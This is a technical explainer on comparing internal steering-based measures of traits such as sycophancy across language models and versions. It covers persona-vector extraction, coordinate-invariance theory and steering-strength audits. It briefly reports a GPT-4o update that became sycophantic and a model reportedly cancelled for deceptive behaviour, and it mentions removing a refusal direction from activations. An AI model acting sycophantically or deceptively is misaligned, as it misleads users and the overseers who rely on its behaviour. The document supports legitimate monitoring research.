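# Comparing steering-based behaviour measures across models, checkpoints and versions

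## What a steering-based measure is and what a comparison asks of it

A steering-based behaviour measure scores a trait of a language model, such as its tendency to flatter the user, using the model's internal numbers rather than its answers alone. Researchers first look for a direction, a pattern in those numbers that goes with the trait. They can then measure how strongly the pattern is present while the model processes a text, or add more of it and record how the answers change, which is called steering. Both techniques work within a single model, but comparing models with them is harder because a pattern that represents flattery in one model may not represent anything in another.

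Developers still have a practical reason to want the comparison, because they would like to know what an update changed before they release it. In April 2025 OpenAI rolled out a version of GPT-4o that was noticeably more sycophantic than the one before, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's offline evaluations had generally looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but no evaluation in the launch process tracked sycophancy. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) uses the episode to argue for comparing an updated model's internals with those of its predecessor, since benchmarks written by people can only test for risks that people have already thought of. It suggests that such a comparison might have flagged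 the change in time, but this is a conjecture because the researchers had not yet applied their method to any frontier model.

Versions can also be compared without looking inside the model. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, OpenAI scrapped the model, due in October 2026, after its own behavioural tests showed more deception than in earlier models. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) found that a method using a language model to spot differences did about as well as one using internal features. So an internal score has to add something to what ordinary testing would show, and it can do that only if the two models' scores are comparable.

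### Layers, activations and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector, a list of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, each of which computes something from it and adds the result back to it. The running total is called the residual stream, and its values at a particular token and layer are the activations that matter here.

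*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. The stream is the sum of the token's original vector and the outputs of all earlier layers, and later layers take their input from that sum. Attention heads copy information from one token's stream to another's, so the vector at the last token of a prompt can hold information about the whole prompt. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

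This additive design makes steering possible because a vector that a researcher adds enters the sum the same way a layer's output does, and the later layers process it along with everything else.

The same design makes comparison difficult. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole residual stream, rotate every matrix that interacts with it to match, and get a model that behaves just as before. The seventh number in the list therefore need not mean the same thing in two models. In trained models, individual coordinates do have some special significance, which *Privileged bases in the transformer residual stream* tentatively attributes to Adam, the algorithm that adjusts the weights during training. But this helps little with comparison, because the same concept need not line up with the same coordinates in two separately trained models.

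### Extracting a persona vector

The best-known method for finding such a direction comes from Runjin Chen and colleagues, whose work Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) summarises. They call the direction for a character trait a persona vector. They mainly studied evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making up facts), using two open models, Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

The method starts with a plain-language description of a trait, such as "sycophancy: excessive agreeableness and flattery". A separate language model turns the description into pairs of system prompts, which are instructions that a chat model receives before the user's question. One prompt in each pair encourages the trait and the other discourages it. The model under study then answers questions under both kinds of prompt.

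Models do not always follow the prompt, so the next step is to filter their responses. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) used 100 responses per trait, generated from 20 prompts, each with five phrasings of the instruction. A judge, again a language model, scored each response from 0 to 100 on whether it expressed the intended persona and on whether it was coherent. The filter kept only responses that cleared a threshold on both scores. Without it, polite but unflattering answers would be grouped with the flattering ones and weaken the contrast.

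For every surviving response the researchers record the residual stream at one chosen layer, averaged over the tokens of the response. They average again within each group and subtract. In the notation of *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook that sets out the procedure, the persona vector at layer $\ell$ is

$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{|S^+|}\sum_{i \in S^+} a_\ell^{(i)} \;-\; \frac{1}{|S^-|}\sum_{j \in S^-} a_\ell^{(j)}$$

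where $S^+$ holds the responses that show the trait, $S^-$ those that do not, and $a_\ell^{(i)}$ is the average activation for response $i$. This is a difference of means. Whatever the two groups have in common, such as the subject of the questions or the language, cancels in the subtraction. The trait remains, and so does anything else that differs systematically between the groups. If flattering answers also tend to be longer, some of the vector may be about length.

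Chen and colleagues therefore test the vector by steering with it. When they add the sycophancy vector, the model flatters the user, which is evidence that the vector causes the behaviour and doesn't just correlate with it. They also use the steering test to choose the layer, keeping the one where the effect is strongest. The method needs only a description of the trait, so it takes little effort to run for many traits. But someone has to think of the trait first, so a set of persona vectors would miss some of the same problems as the evaluations that missed GPT-4o's sycophancy.

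### Two scores from one direction

The projection score is how far an activation lies along the direction:

$$p(x) = \frac{v_\ell^{\top} h_\ell(x)}{\lVert v_\ell \rVert}$$

Here $h_\ell(x)$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ for text $x$. For monitoring, researchers usually take it at the last prompt token, so that the score is available before the model starts to answer.

The steering effect is a change in behaviour. Researchers add the direction at strength $\alpha$ while the model generates text, have a judge rate the output for the trait, and subtract the rating of the same model without the addition:

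$$\Delta(M, v, \alpha) = \tau(M \text{ steered by } \alpha v) - \tau(M)$$

where $\tau$ is the average trait rating. The layer and the strength together form the operating point, and the number means little without it. (A given raw strength is also a different intervention in each model, as Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, show, so comparisons need some normalization.)

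The projection score and the steering effect can move in opposite directions, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model's residual stream has only two entries and the sycophancy direction is $(1, 0)$. On a set of neutral prompts, the old version of the model has an average activation of $(2, 5)$ and the new version $(6, 5)$, so their projection scores are 2 and 6. The judge rates the old version's answers 10 out of 100 for sycophancy and the new version's 70. Steering both by three units raises the old version's rating to 50 and the new version's, which has less room to rise, to 85. The steering effects are therefore 40 and 15. The update made the model much more sycophantic and tripled its projection score, but the steering effect fell by more than half. Treating the steering effect as a measure of how sycophantic the model is would lead to the wrong conclusion that the update had reduced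 sycophancy.

An average effect can also hide differences between prompts. An average of 10 might mean that every prompt moved up by 10, or that half moved up by 40 and the rest moved down by 20. For this reason, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) separately measures the fraction of samples on which steering pushes the model in the wrong direction.

The best direction for detecting a trait is generally not the best for steering it. Suppose sycophantic and ordinary answers differ on average by one unit in each of two coordinates, but the second coordinate also varies with the topic and has nine times the variance of the first. If the two coordinates vary independently, a probe, meaning a linear function fitted to detect the trait, should weight the first nine times as heavily as the second. The difference of means still points along $(1, 1)$, because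 the answers differ equally in both coordinates. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a series of directions between these two extremes on three models. They compared the directions at a fixed side-effect budget, meaning equal disturbance to the model's predictions on neutral text. For truthfulness and sentiment, steering worked best along directions closer to the difference of means in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

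*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) notes that people routinely use probes as steering vectors and vice versa, although a probe is a set of coefficients and a steering vector is a displacement. Researchers often overlook the distinction because both are stored as arrays of the same length. A wide gap between the two groups of activations also does not guarantee strong steering. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found no relationship between the size of the gap and steering performance across 50 behaviours. It tested the raw size of the gap, which leaves open whether separation relative to the spread within each group would predict performance better.

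### Checkpoints, releases and families

How much two models have in common depends on their history. Checkpoints are snapshots of the weights that developers save during one training run. Training changes the weights in small steps, so neighbouring checkpoints have nearly the same coordinates, and a direction from one has an obvious counterpart in the next. The direction drifts as these changes add up over a long run.

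Successive releases often share a pretrained base model, which only continues text until the developer trains it further to act as an assistant. Each major GPT-4o update involved new training of this later kind, and OpenAI intends to keep the base model of the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra for future GPT-6 models. Releases built from the same base start out with the same internal coordinates. But a new version may come from a new pretraining run, and then it does not share the previous version's coordinates, even if the names are similar.

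Models from different families share no such starting point. They split text into different tokens, and they differ in the number of layers and the length of the residual vector. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, has 32 layers, and Gemma-3-12B has 48. Scales also differ. Sadeghi and Becker found that the average variance per coordinate within a class of texts was about 0.01 in the Llama model and between 4,000 and 7,000 in Gemma. A direction from one family can't be used directly in another, because the coordinates wouldn't correspond even if the vectors had the same length. Researchers first need to translate the direction, usually with an affine map (a linear transformation plus an offset) that they fit by running both models on the same texts.

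Researchers can avoid the translation by re-extraction, which means running the whole recipe again in each model. This works for any pair of models and gives each a direction that suits it. The drawback is that the measure changes along with the model. Moskvoretskii and colleagues, who followed persona vectors through the pretraining of the open model OLMo-3-7B, could not even keep the prompts constant. Because base models do not follow system prompts, the team described a character called Alex and asked what Alex would do. Among the "evil" responses that passed the filter, sadism also became more common in the early part of training. Two evil vectors from the same recipe may thus represent somewhat different kinds of evil.

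Using the same steering vector on both models keeps the measure fixed but makes a lower score on the new model ambiguous. The new model may have less of the trait, or it may have just as much and represent it along a slightly different direction. Testing both the old vector and one re-extracted from the new model helps distinguish these explanations. If the old vector has lost its steering effect but the re-extracted one works as well as the old one used to, the representation has probably changed direction.

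### What a comparison can claim

The weakest claim is that two models have similar directions. Similarity is usually measured by the cosine of the angle between the directions, which is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. This makes sense only when both directions lie in the same space. A stronger claim is that one direction works in both models, so that adding it to either changes the behaviour in the expected way. The strongest claim is that two models with the same score show the behaviour to the same degree.

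The cosine between two steering vectors is poor evidence of whether they will change a model's behaviour. In OLMo-3, the earliest persona vectors had a cosine of only about 0.3 with the vectors from the end of pretraining, but the earliest vectors still steered the finished chat model. A cosine of 0.3 is well above chance, since two random directions in a space of four thousand dimensions rarely exceed 0.05. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) reports cosines of 0.30 to 0.64 between vectors extracted from different datasets in a single model, Qwen-3.5 9B, where steering had no effect on behaviour. The two results don't contradict each other, because the traits and set-ups differ, but they make it hard to name a cosine above which a direction will reliably steer a model.

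Even when a direction works in both models, the same projection score can correspond to different levels of the trait. Suppose a score of 4 corresponds to a sycophancy rating of 30 in the old version and 60 in the new one. The score may rise with sycophancy in both versions, and steering may succeed in both, but a score of 4 before and after the update would hide the doubling of the rating. Similarly, steering that raises the rating from 20 to 40 in one model and from 60 to 80 in another has the same measured effect, although the two models behave very differently.

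Psychologists who give one questionnaire to several populations call the missing property measurement invariance, which means that a score relates to the trait in the same way in every group. Chen and colleagues report that persona-vector scores track behaviour within a model, but the relationship could still differ between models. To support the strongest claim, researchers would have to measure behaviour independently in both models, plot it against the score, and find that the two curves coincide.

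## Mathematical results on which quantities can be compared

Two transformers can compute the same function in different coordinates, so a number read from activations may describe the coordinates rather than the model. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Louie Hong Yao, Yuhao Li and Shengchao Liu argue that a claim about a representation is incomplete until one specifies which changes of coordinates count as no change. For example, claiming that two sycophancy directions are 30 degrees apart assumes that stretching one axis of the space would be a real change, since stretching alters angles. It takes a much weaker assumption to claim only that both directions lie in the same ten-dimensional subspace.

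The permitted coordinate changes form a group, which means that chaining two of them or undoing one gives another permitted change. A claim has four ingredients: the group, the kind of object the researcher extracts, the procedure $F$ that extracts it from the activations $\phi$, and the statement $P$ about the extracted object $m$. A claim that doesn't depend on coordinates meets two conditions for every transformation $g$ in the group. First, changing coordinates and then extracting the object must give the same result as extracting it and then converting it, so $F(g\phi) = g\,F(\phi)$. Second, the statement must be true of the converted object exactly when it is true of the original, so $P(gm) = P(m)$.

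The distinction between a vector and its direction matters because researchers often use one vector in two ways. Yao, Li and Liu give the example of Arditi and colleagues, who in their 2024 study of refusal added a difference-of-means vector to activations and also removed each activation's component along that vector. Both interventions worked. The vector's length affects the result of adding it, but removal depends only on its direction, so comparing the vector's length between two models would be irrelevant to the removal experiment.

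### What isometries, similarities and affine maps preserve

The coordinate changes have the form $h' = Ah + t$, where $A$ is an invertible matrix and $t$ is a fixed offset. The affine group allows any invertible $A$. The similarity group allows only $A = sQ$, where $Q$ is a rotation or reflection and $s$ is a positive number. The isometry group also requires $s = 1$.

Isometries preserve lengths. Similarities multiply all lengths by the same factor, so angles survive but absolute lengths do not. General affine maps can change angles too. They still keep parallel lines parallel, and they preserve the dimension of a subspace and the way that subspaces intersect. Yao, Li and Liu sort common quantities by the largest group that leaves each one unchanged:

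| Largest group | Quantities | What the quantity depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Affine | Exact rank, span, containment and intersection of subspaces, canonical correlation analysis | Linear relations only |
| Similarity | Cosine, angles between subspaces, leading principal subspace, effective rank, linear CKA, nearest-neighbour agreement | Angles, or ratios of lengths or variances |
| Isometry | Norm, distance, size of an intervention, Procrustes distance, reconstruction loss | A fixed unit of length |
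| Signed permutations of a dictionary's latents | Sparsity penalty | The individual latent axes |

(Canonical correlation analysis looks for linear combinations of two sets of activations that rise and fall together. Linear CKA compares which texts each model represents as alike, and Procrustes distance is the mismatch left after the best rotation.)

The projection score needs even more than a fixed unit of length. If a similarity changes the activations, the score becomes

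$$p'(x) = s\,p(x) + \frac{(Qv)^{\top}t}{\lVert v\rVert}.$$

The factor $s$ multiplies every score, and the offset shifts every score by the same amount. An isometry has $s = 1$, so it preserves the difference between two texts' scores but may change the scores themselves. A researcher who compares an absolute score of 4 in two models assumes that the models share both a unit and a zero point.

Choosing the largest group can leave a measure unable to distinguish models, so it isn't automatically the cautious option. Yao, Li and Liu, citing earlier work on similarity measures, point out that this happens when a measure is unchanged by all invertible linear maps and the vectors have at least as many dimensions as there are sampled texts. With 4,096-dimensional activations and 4,000 texts, some linear map will generally turn one model's activations into the other's exactly, even if the models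 have nothing in common.

### Why steering vectors and probes transform differently

A difference of means subtracts one average activation, $m_-$, from another, $m_+$. After an affine change of coordinates it becomes

$$v' = (Am_+ + t) - (Am_- + t) = A(m_+ - m_-) = Av.$$

The offset $t$ cancels, so the vector $v$ becomes $Av$. Steering is consistent with this, because adding $\alpha Av$ to $h'$ gives $A(h + \alpha v) + t$, which is the original steered activation in the new coordinates.

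A probe has to satisfy a different requirement. It reads an activation as $w^{\top}h + b$, and a correct conversion keeps that reading the same for every $h$:

$$w'^{\top}(Ah + t) + b' = w^{\top}h + b.$$

Matching the terms that contain $h$ gives $A^{\top}w' = w$, so $w' = A^{-\top}w$, where $A^{-\top}$ is the inverse transpose of $A$. Matching the constants gives $b' = b - w'^{\top}t$. Roughly, if a coordinate change makes the numbers on one axis ten times larger, the probe's weight on that axis has to become ten times smaller.

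For example, $A = \mathrm{diag}(10, 1)$ only changes the units on the first axis, multiplying the first coordinate by ten and leaving the second alone. The steering vector $(1, 1)$ becomes $(10, 1)$, and its cosine with the first axis rises from 0.71 to 0.995. A probe with weights $(1, 1)$ becomes $(0.1, 1)$. Its reading of the steering vector was $1 + 1 = 2$ and is still $0.1 \times 10 + 1 \times 1 = 2$, but the cosine between the probe and the steering vector drops from 1 to 0.20.

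The change distorts projection scores more than cosines in this example. The activations $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, from two texts, both score 0.71 along the original steering vector. After the change they score 9.95 and 0.10, a hundredfold difference, while the converted probe still gives 1 for both. The projection score uses a steering vector as a probe, but steering vectors and probes transform the same way only if $A$ is a rotation or reflection.

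Yao, Li and Liu prove that in two or more dimensions, the only rule that turns probes into steering vectors consistently under every change of coordinates is the one that always returns zero. A two-dimensional example shows why. If a probe reads the first coordinate, its steering vector must stay the same under every coordinate change that leaves that reading unchanged. But stretching the second coordinate changes any vector with a nonzero second component, and adding the first coordinate to the second changes any vector with a nonzero first component, so only the zero vector is left.

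Once an inner product is chosen to define perpendicularity and unit length, the usual conversion between probes and vectors works under isometries. Under similarities, it still gives the right direction but not the right length. The cosine between a probe and a steering vector can therefore be meaningful, but it depends on the chosen inner product as well as on the probe and the vector.

These laws also imply that some recipes for re-extraction are better than others. If an exact affine map relates two models' activations, running the difference-of-means recipe on the same texts in each model gives exactly corresponding vectors. Fitting a probe with the usual penalty on large weights doesn't guarantee this, because the penalty depends on the units of each coordinate. Principal component analysis doesn't either, because stretching an axis can change which direction has the most variance.

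### Which coordinate changes a transformer allows

A real transformer's residual stream does not allow the coordinate stretch in the example. Most current open models apply RMSNorm before a layer reads the stream, which divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. Stretching $(1, 1)$ to $(10, 1)$ raises the root mean square from 1 to 7.1, whereas $(0, 1)$ keeps its old value. Correcting for this would require a different factor for each text, so no fixed change to the later weights could do it. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) allow any invertible $A$ in an appendix to *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, but they derive this for a plain layer with neither normalization nor a residual stream.

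Rotations do not have this problem because they don't change the root mean square, as *ARO* (2026) notes for RMSNorm without gains. The gains restrict the choice further. If the two coordinates have gains of 2 and 1, swapping the coordinates only requires swapping the gains, but after a 45-degree rotation, the same scaling would require mixing the coordinates, which separate gains can't do. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, proves that, among rotations and reflections, only signed permutations (reordering coordinates and flipping their signs) are generally allowed while the gains stay in place. If the gains are first merged into the neighbouring weight matrices, all rotations are allowed again. For models with LayerNorm, which also subtracts the average of the coordinates, only reorderings and a flip of every sign at once are allowed.

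The numerical tests agree with the theorem. Permitted relabellings of seven models changed the logits (the model's scores for possible next tokens) by at most 0.00013, while flipping signs independently in GPT-2, which uses LayerNorm, changed them by 105.8. Sweeney also relabelled TinyLlama-1.1B together with its steering vectors for sentiment, sycophancy and refusal. The steering effects changed by at most 0.00003, even though the indices of each vector's ten largest coordinates were almost entirely new.

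With RMSNorm, the residual stream can also be rescaled with almost no effect on the model's answers. Suppose a developer doubles the token embeddings and everything that the layers write into the residual stream. RMSNorm divides the factor out, so the model gives the same answers, apart from tiny differences caused by the constant that implementations add to avoid dividing by zero. But the residual-stream activations and their projection scores double, and a steering vector of the same raw length has about half its former effect. Two models with identical behaviour can therefore have the same cosines but different raw projection scores.

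Angles between directions in one model's residual stream can be compared fairly reliably, because rotations and uniform scaling both preserve them. But an attention head compares "query" vectors with "key" vectors through their dot products, so transforming the queries by an invertible matrix and the keys by its inverse transpose leaves the head's computation unchanged. Yao, Li and Liu show that rotary position encoding, which most current models use, narrows the choice of matrix but still lets different planes stretch by different amounts. Angles between directions found among keys or queries are therefore not well defined unless the researcher adds a convention.

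They also address the objection that training produces one set of weights, whose geometry is a fact about the model in hand. They accept this, but say that the geometry is a fact about the weights and the training procedure together, and that anyone who wants to generalize must show that it is stable across seeds and runs. This requirement is reasonable for separate training runs and less pressing for neighbouring checkpoints.

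Separately trained models don't have to be related by any of these changes. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) reviews a theorem about two models that assign exactly the same probabilities to every next token. If the vectors involved span the whole space, some invertible matrix $A$ turns one model's final activations into the other's, and $A^{-\top}$ does the same for the tokens' output vectors, measured relative to a reference token. These are the same two laws as before, since a token's score is a linear function of the final activation. The theorem covers only the last layer and requires the probabilities to be exactly equal.

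Nearly equal output probabilities do not guarantee that a good affine map exists between two models' final activations. Nielsen and colleagues construct pairs of models whose output probabilities get as close as one likes while no linear map relates their final activations. They rearrange the clusters of inputs in one model and lengthen the output vectors in both. Both models then give nearly all their probability to the same answer, so which clusters are neighbours hardly affects those probabilities. This is a worst case, and in their synthetic experiments wider networks tended to have more similar representations.

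In practice, maps between even closely related models can fit poorly. Sweeney fitted maps between the activations of Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, which come from different pretraining runs, and measured how much of the variance in new activations they explained. A map that only reordered coordinates and flipped signs did worse than predicting the average activation. The best rotation explained 15% of the variance, and an unrestricted linear map explained 47%. Models that share a base are much easier to match, because fine-tuning left 96% to 100% of coordinates in place in the pairs Sweeney tested.

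### Different vectors with the same steering effect

So far the question has been how one vector looks in different coordinates. Even in a single model with fixed coordinates, however, the steering effect doesn't determine the vector. Venkatesh and Kurapath start from a linear approximation. Let $o$ be the logits and $J$ the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives that records how each logit responds to a small change in each coordinate of the activation. Then

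$$o(h + \alpha v) \approx o(h) + \alpha Jv.$$

If the later layers do not respond to some direction $u$, so that $Ju = 0$, then $J(v + u) = Jv$, and the vectors $v$ and $v + u$ have the same first-order effect. These directions form the null space of $J$, whose dimension is the number of entries in the residual vector minus the rank of $J$. If that dimension is at least one, infinitely many steering vectors have the same first-order effect as $v$.

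This is a serious problem for the projection score, because two vectors with the same steering effect can give scores that change in opposite directions. Suppose the later layers ignore the second of two coordinates, so steering with $(1, 0)$ and with $(1, 2)$ has the same effect. If an update moves the average activation on some set of prompts from $(2, 5)$ to $(6, 1)$, the projection score rises from 2 to 6 along $(1, 0)$ but falls from 5.4 to 3.6 along $(1, 2)$. A researcher could not use steering results to choose between the two vectors.

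The experiments support the result less clearly than the algebra does. Venkatesh and Kurapath steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct for five traits, such as formality and truthfulness, then repeated the steering with a random perpendicular vector added. Classifiers rated the outputs almost the same, with average differences of 0.12 and 0.13 standard deviations. But when the added vector was as long as the steering vector, it shifted Llama's logits by 54% to 84% as much as steering had, and Qwen's by 85% to 105%. A vector in the null space would barely have changed the logits. The later layers did respond to the added vectors, but in ways the classifiers didn't detect.

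This may be enough to cause problems for measurement, because a steering effect is a change in a trait rating, not in the full set of logits. Two vectors that change the rating equally can still give different projection scores, whether or not their difference lies in a null space.

Another of their comparisons is harder to interpret. In Llama, the difference-of-means vector for sentiment and the first principal component of the activations had a cosine of −0.54, but the ratings under the two differed by only 0.19 standard deviations. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, and in the linear approximation reversing a vector reverses its effect. Similar ratings from these partly opposed vectors could therefore also mean that neither vector changed the ratings much.

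### How large the null space is

Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate that only 57 to 63 of Llama's 4,096 dimensions are active, which would leave a null space of more than 4,000 dimensions. They base this on the variance of activations over 200 prompts rather than on the Jacobian. If each prompt contributes one activation, the activations can vary in at most 199 dimensions, whatever the model. Adding a direction in which activations rarely vary may also still have a large effect. They acknowledge that they have not verified that the low-variance directions coincide with the Jacobian's null space.

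Direct calculations of the Jacobian give some support to the general idea. Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, multiplied the Jacobians of all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B and found an effective rank of about 7. For OLMo 3 7B, the effective rank fell from about 326 before training to 42 at the end of pretraining, so the narrowing is mostly learned. But effective rank measures how concentrated the response is, and the remaining directions still have weak effects. The calculation also uses one token at a time without context, and it starts at the first layer, whereas a steering vector is usually added around the middle and passes through fewer layers.

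The null space also differs from prompt to prompt. If the later layers respond only to the first coordinate on one prompt and only to the second on another, each prompt has an ignored direction but no direction is ignored on both. A vector that is invisible in general has to be in the null space for every prompt. *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (Sarkar and Deka, 2026) estimates that about 1,990 of the 2,304 dimensions at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B matter on average over ordinary text. This is weak evidence against a large null space shared by all prompts, because the method is indirect and the 95% interval runs from 545 to 5,130, well above the total number of dimensions.

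Two steering vectors that look equivalent for tiny additions may have different effects at the strengths people actually use. Suppose a later layer responds to the second coordinate only when it exceeds 3, and the activation is $(2, 1)$. The Jacobian there is zero in the second coordinate, so tiny additions of $(1, 2)$ and $(1, 0)$ have the same effect. Adding $(1, 2)$ once brings the second coordinate just to the threshold. Adding it twice brings the coordinate to 5, and the output changes in a way that adding $(1, 0)$ twice would not produce. Real models show something similar. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, rotated early activations towards various directions in six models and found that later activations hardly changed at first and then changed sharply. Directions from contrasting prompts had stronger effects than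 random ones, and an even mixture of two such directions had to go further than it would if the response depended only on overall size.

### How data and recipe narrow the choice

Although many steering vectors can have the same effect, the difference of means is a single vector once the texts, layer and token positions are fixed, and it includes any part that later layers ignore. Re-extraction with a fixed recipe therefore remains usable despite the theorem. However, a successful steering test does not justify every component of the vector. For example, a stray component for answer length could survive without weakening the steering effect, and every projection score would then partly reflect answer length.

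Changing the recipe can change the vector a great deal. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, obtained refusal vectors by difference of means, by training on next-token prediction, and by training on preferences between answers. In Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, the vectors had cosines of only 0.10 to 0.42 with one another. Yet the connections they acted through in the model overlapped by about 90%, and the connections found for one vector also accounted for most of the effect of the others. Projection scores from different recipes are therefore different measures, even if the vectors all steer refusal well.

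Extra assumptions can narrow the choice further. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) note that one type of sparse autoencoder, which learns from the differences between pairs of texts, is guaranteed in theory to recover the underlying concepts. But in their tests on Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, steering with a feature that responded to only one of four concepts often changed several of them.

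### What the theory leaves to experiment

Raw projection scores from models with unrelated coordinates are not comparable, and taking a cosine between their directions requires a map from one model's coordinates to the other's. The mathematics does not determine which map to use. Sweeney proves that no rule based only on what two models compute can identify the matching coordinates. Relabelling one model's coordinates leaves its function unchanged, so such a rule would give the same answer even though the correct answer had changed. A researcher needs the activations themselves or knowledge of how the models were trained, and then has to test whether the resulting map works for the trait in question.

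Models with equal scores can behave differently even when the map between them is perfect. Suppose an update changes only the layers after the one where a researcher reads the sycophancy direction. On any given text, both versions have the same activations at that layer, and therefore the same projection scores. But the updated layers may turn those activations into a much more flattering answer.

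## Controlled audits of units, layers and steering strength

A developer can rescale a model's residual stream almost without changing its answers, so a gap between two models' raw scores may only be a difference in scale. Wu and colleagues steered 17 open models from five families (Qwen, Llama, Phi, Mistral and Gemma), with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters, to test whether their conclusions depended on the units, layer and steering strength.

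The steering directions represented concepts rather than character traits. The direction for "Paris" was the average activation on a few sentences about the city minus the average on ten neutral sentences. This direction was added while the model read short neutral prompts, and the outcome measured was the change in the probabilities of words such as "Eiffel". The exact numbers may not carry over to a trait like sycophancy, but raw units would cause the same problem for any direction.

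### The apparent effect of model size

The simplest version of the method adds the raw difference-of-means vector at a fixed layer, with the same multiplier in every model, and records the probability of the concept's first token. Across five Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the effect measured this way rose steadily with size, which could be mistaken for evidence that steerability emerges in larger models. An earlier study that Wu and colleagues cite had instead found that steering became less effective as models grew.

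The same multiplier produced interventions whose relative strength differed more than twofold across the five models. The added vector was between 0.12 and 0.27 times as long as the residual stream. This ratio did not rise steadily with model size, so it explains why the raw scores are not comparable, but not why they happened to increase with size.

Wu and colleagues propose four rules for a fair comparison:

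1. Choose directions, layers and strengths on one part of the data and score them on another.
2. Scale every direction to unit length and express its strength as a fraction of the residual norm.
3. Check that the effect is specific. The Paris direction must raise Paris words relative to Tokyo words, the Tokyo direction must do the reverse, and random directions must not have the effect.
4. Compare scores with a null distribution, for example from shuffled labels or made-up concepts, and report confidence intervals.

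Under these rules, they tested 24 concepts on a grid of three depths and five strengths. They picked the best grid point using three quarters of the concepts, scored it on the remaining quarter, and rotated the quarters. Steering worked at every model size, with average effects of 9.4, 17.2, 6.9, 13.2 and 13.1 log-probability units from the smallest model to the largest. The fitted slope was +0.31 per doubling of size, with a 95% interval from −0.11 to +0.73.

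The failure to detect a trend here is weaker than evidence that there is none. A slope of +0.73 would increase the effect by about 3.3 from the smallest model to the largest, which is more than a quarter of the average effect. Wu and colleagues estimate that ruling out a slope of +0.3 would take three to four times as many concepts or models.

The interval also leaves out some of the uncertainty. It comes from resampling the concepts, so it describes how the slope might change with other concepts on the same five models. But these models were trained separately, and models of neighbouring size differ a lot, as the drop from 17.2 to 6.9 shows. An ordinary regression that treats each model's average as one observation gives nearly the same slope with an interval of roughly −3.7 to +4.3, so five models are too few to settle whether size matters.

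### What the factor decomposition leaves undecided

To find out which choice had produced the apparent rise, Wu and colleagues tested raw units and norm fractions, each with a fixed operating point and with one selected on held-out concepts. In all four cases they measured the contrast between target and control words instead of the first token's probability. None of the four slopes was significant. The slope was +0.22 (−0.02 to +0.62) with raw units and a fixed operating point, and +0.31 (−2.87 to +4.05) with norm fractions and a selected operating point. They attribute the second, much wider interval to using three prompts per concept instead of six.

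They conclude that the rise depended on the combination of raw units, the first-token readout and the fixed operating point, and that correcting any one of these removes it. I think this conclusion is stronger than the decomposition supports.

The combination with raw units and a fixed operating point kept two of the three uncorrected choices, and its interval only just includes zero. The corrections mostly made the trend less certain. They did not flatten it, since the fully corrected slope is larger than the slope for this combination.

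The readout is a plausible cause, because the same increase in a token's logit can change its probability by very different amounts. Raising the logit by 3, relative to all the others, raises a probability of 0.001 to 0.02 and a probability of 0.1 to 0.69. A model that already gives the target word a higher probability would therefore appear easier to steer. The decomposition can't confirm this, because none of its four combinations used the first-token readout.

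Of the other claims in the audit, only one held up in all 17 models. Linear probes recovered the latitude and longitude of cities from the activations, explaining 43% to 68% of the variance. This measure doesn't require choosing a steering strength, and it doesn't depend on the units of the activations because it compares errors in degrees with variation in degrees. Probe accuracy is therefore easier to compare between models than a steering effect or a projection score, but it measures how well the activations encode something, not how much of a trait the model has.

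### How the effect depends on strength and layer

With strength expressed as a fraction of the residual norm, the effect rose to a peak at a low or intermediate strength and then declined. The peak came at different strengths in different models. An example from Llama-3.1-8B shows why the effect declined. At 0.2 of the residual norm, the Paris direction turned a neutral story into one about a street near the Eiffel Tower, but at 0.35 the model just repeated "Parisian" and "Paris France".

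Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, derive a similar pattern for a simplified transformer. Let $M(z)$ be the average log-probability of token $z$ after texts that show the concept, minus its average after texts that do not. Steering at strength $\alpha$ then gives

$$p_\alpha(z) = \frac{p_0(z)\,e^{\alpha M(z)}}{\sum_{z'} p_0(z')\,e^{\alpha M(z')}}.$$

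Suppose "Paris", "France" and "the" start with probabilities of 0.001, 0.009 and 0.99, and their values of $M$ are 3, 2 and 0. The probability of "France" rises to 26% at strength 2 and 29% at strength 3, then falls to 6% at strength 5, when "Paris" reaches 94%. Most tokens' probabilities rise and then fall like this, while the probability of the token with the largest $M$ keeps rising towards 100%. Experiments on eleven language models supported these predictions.

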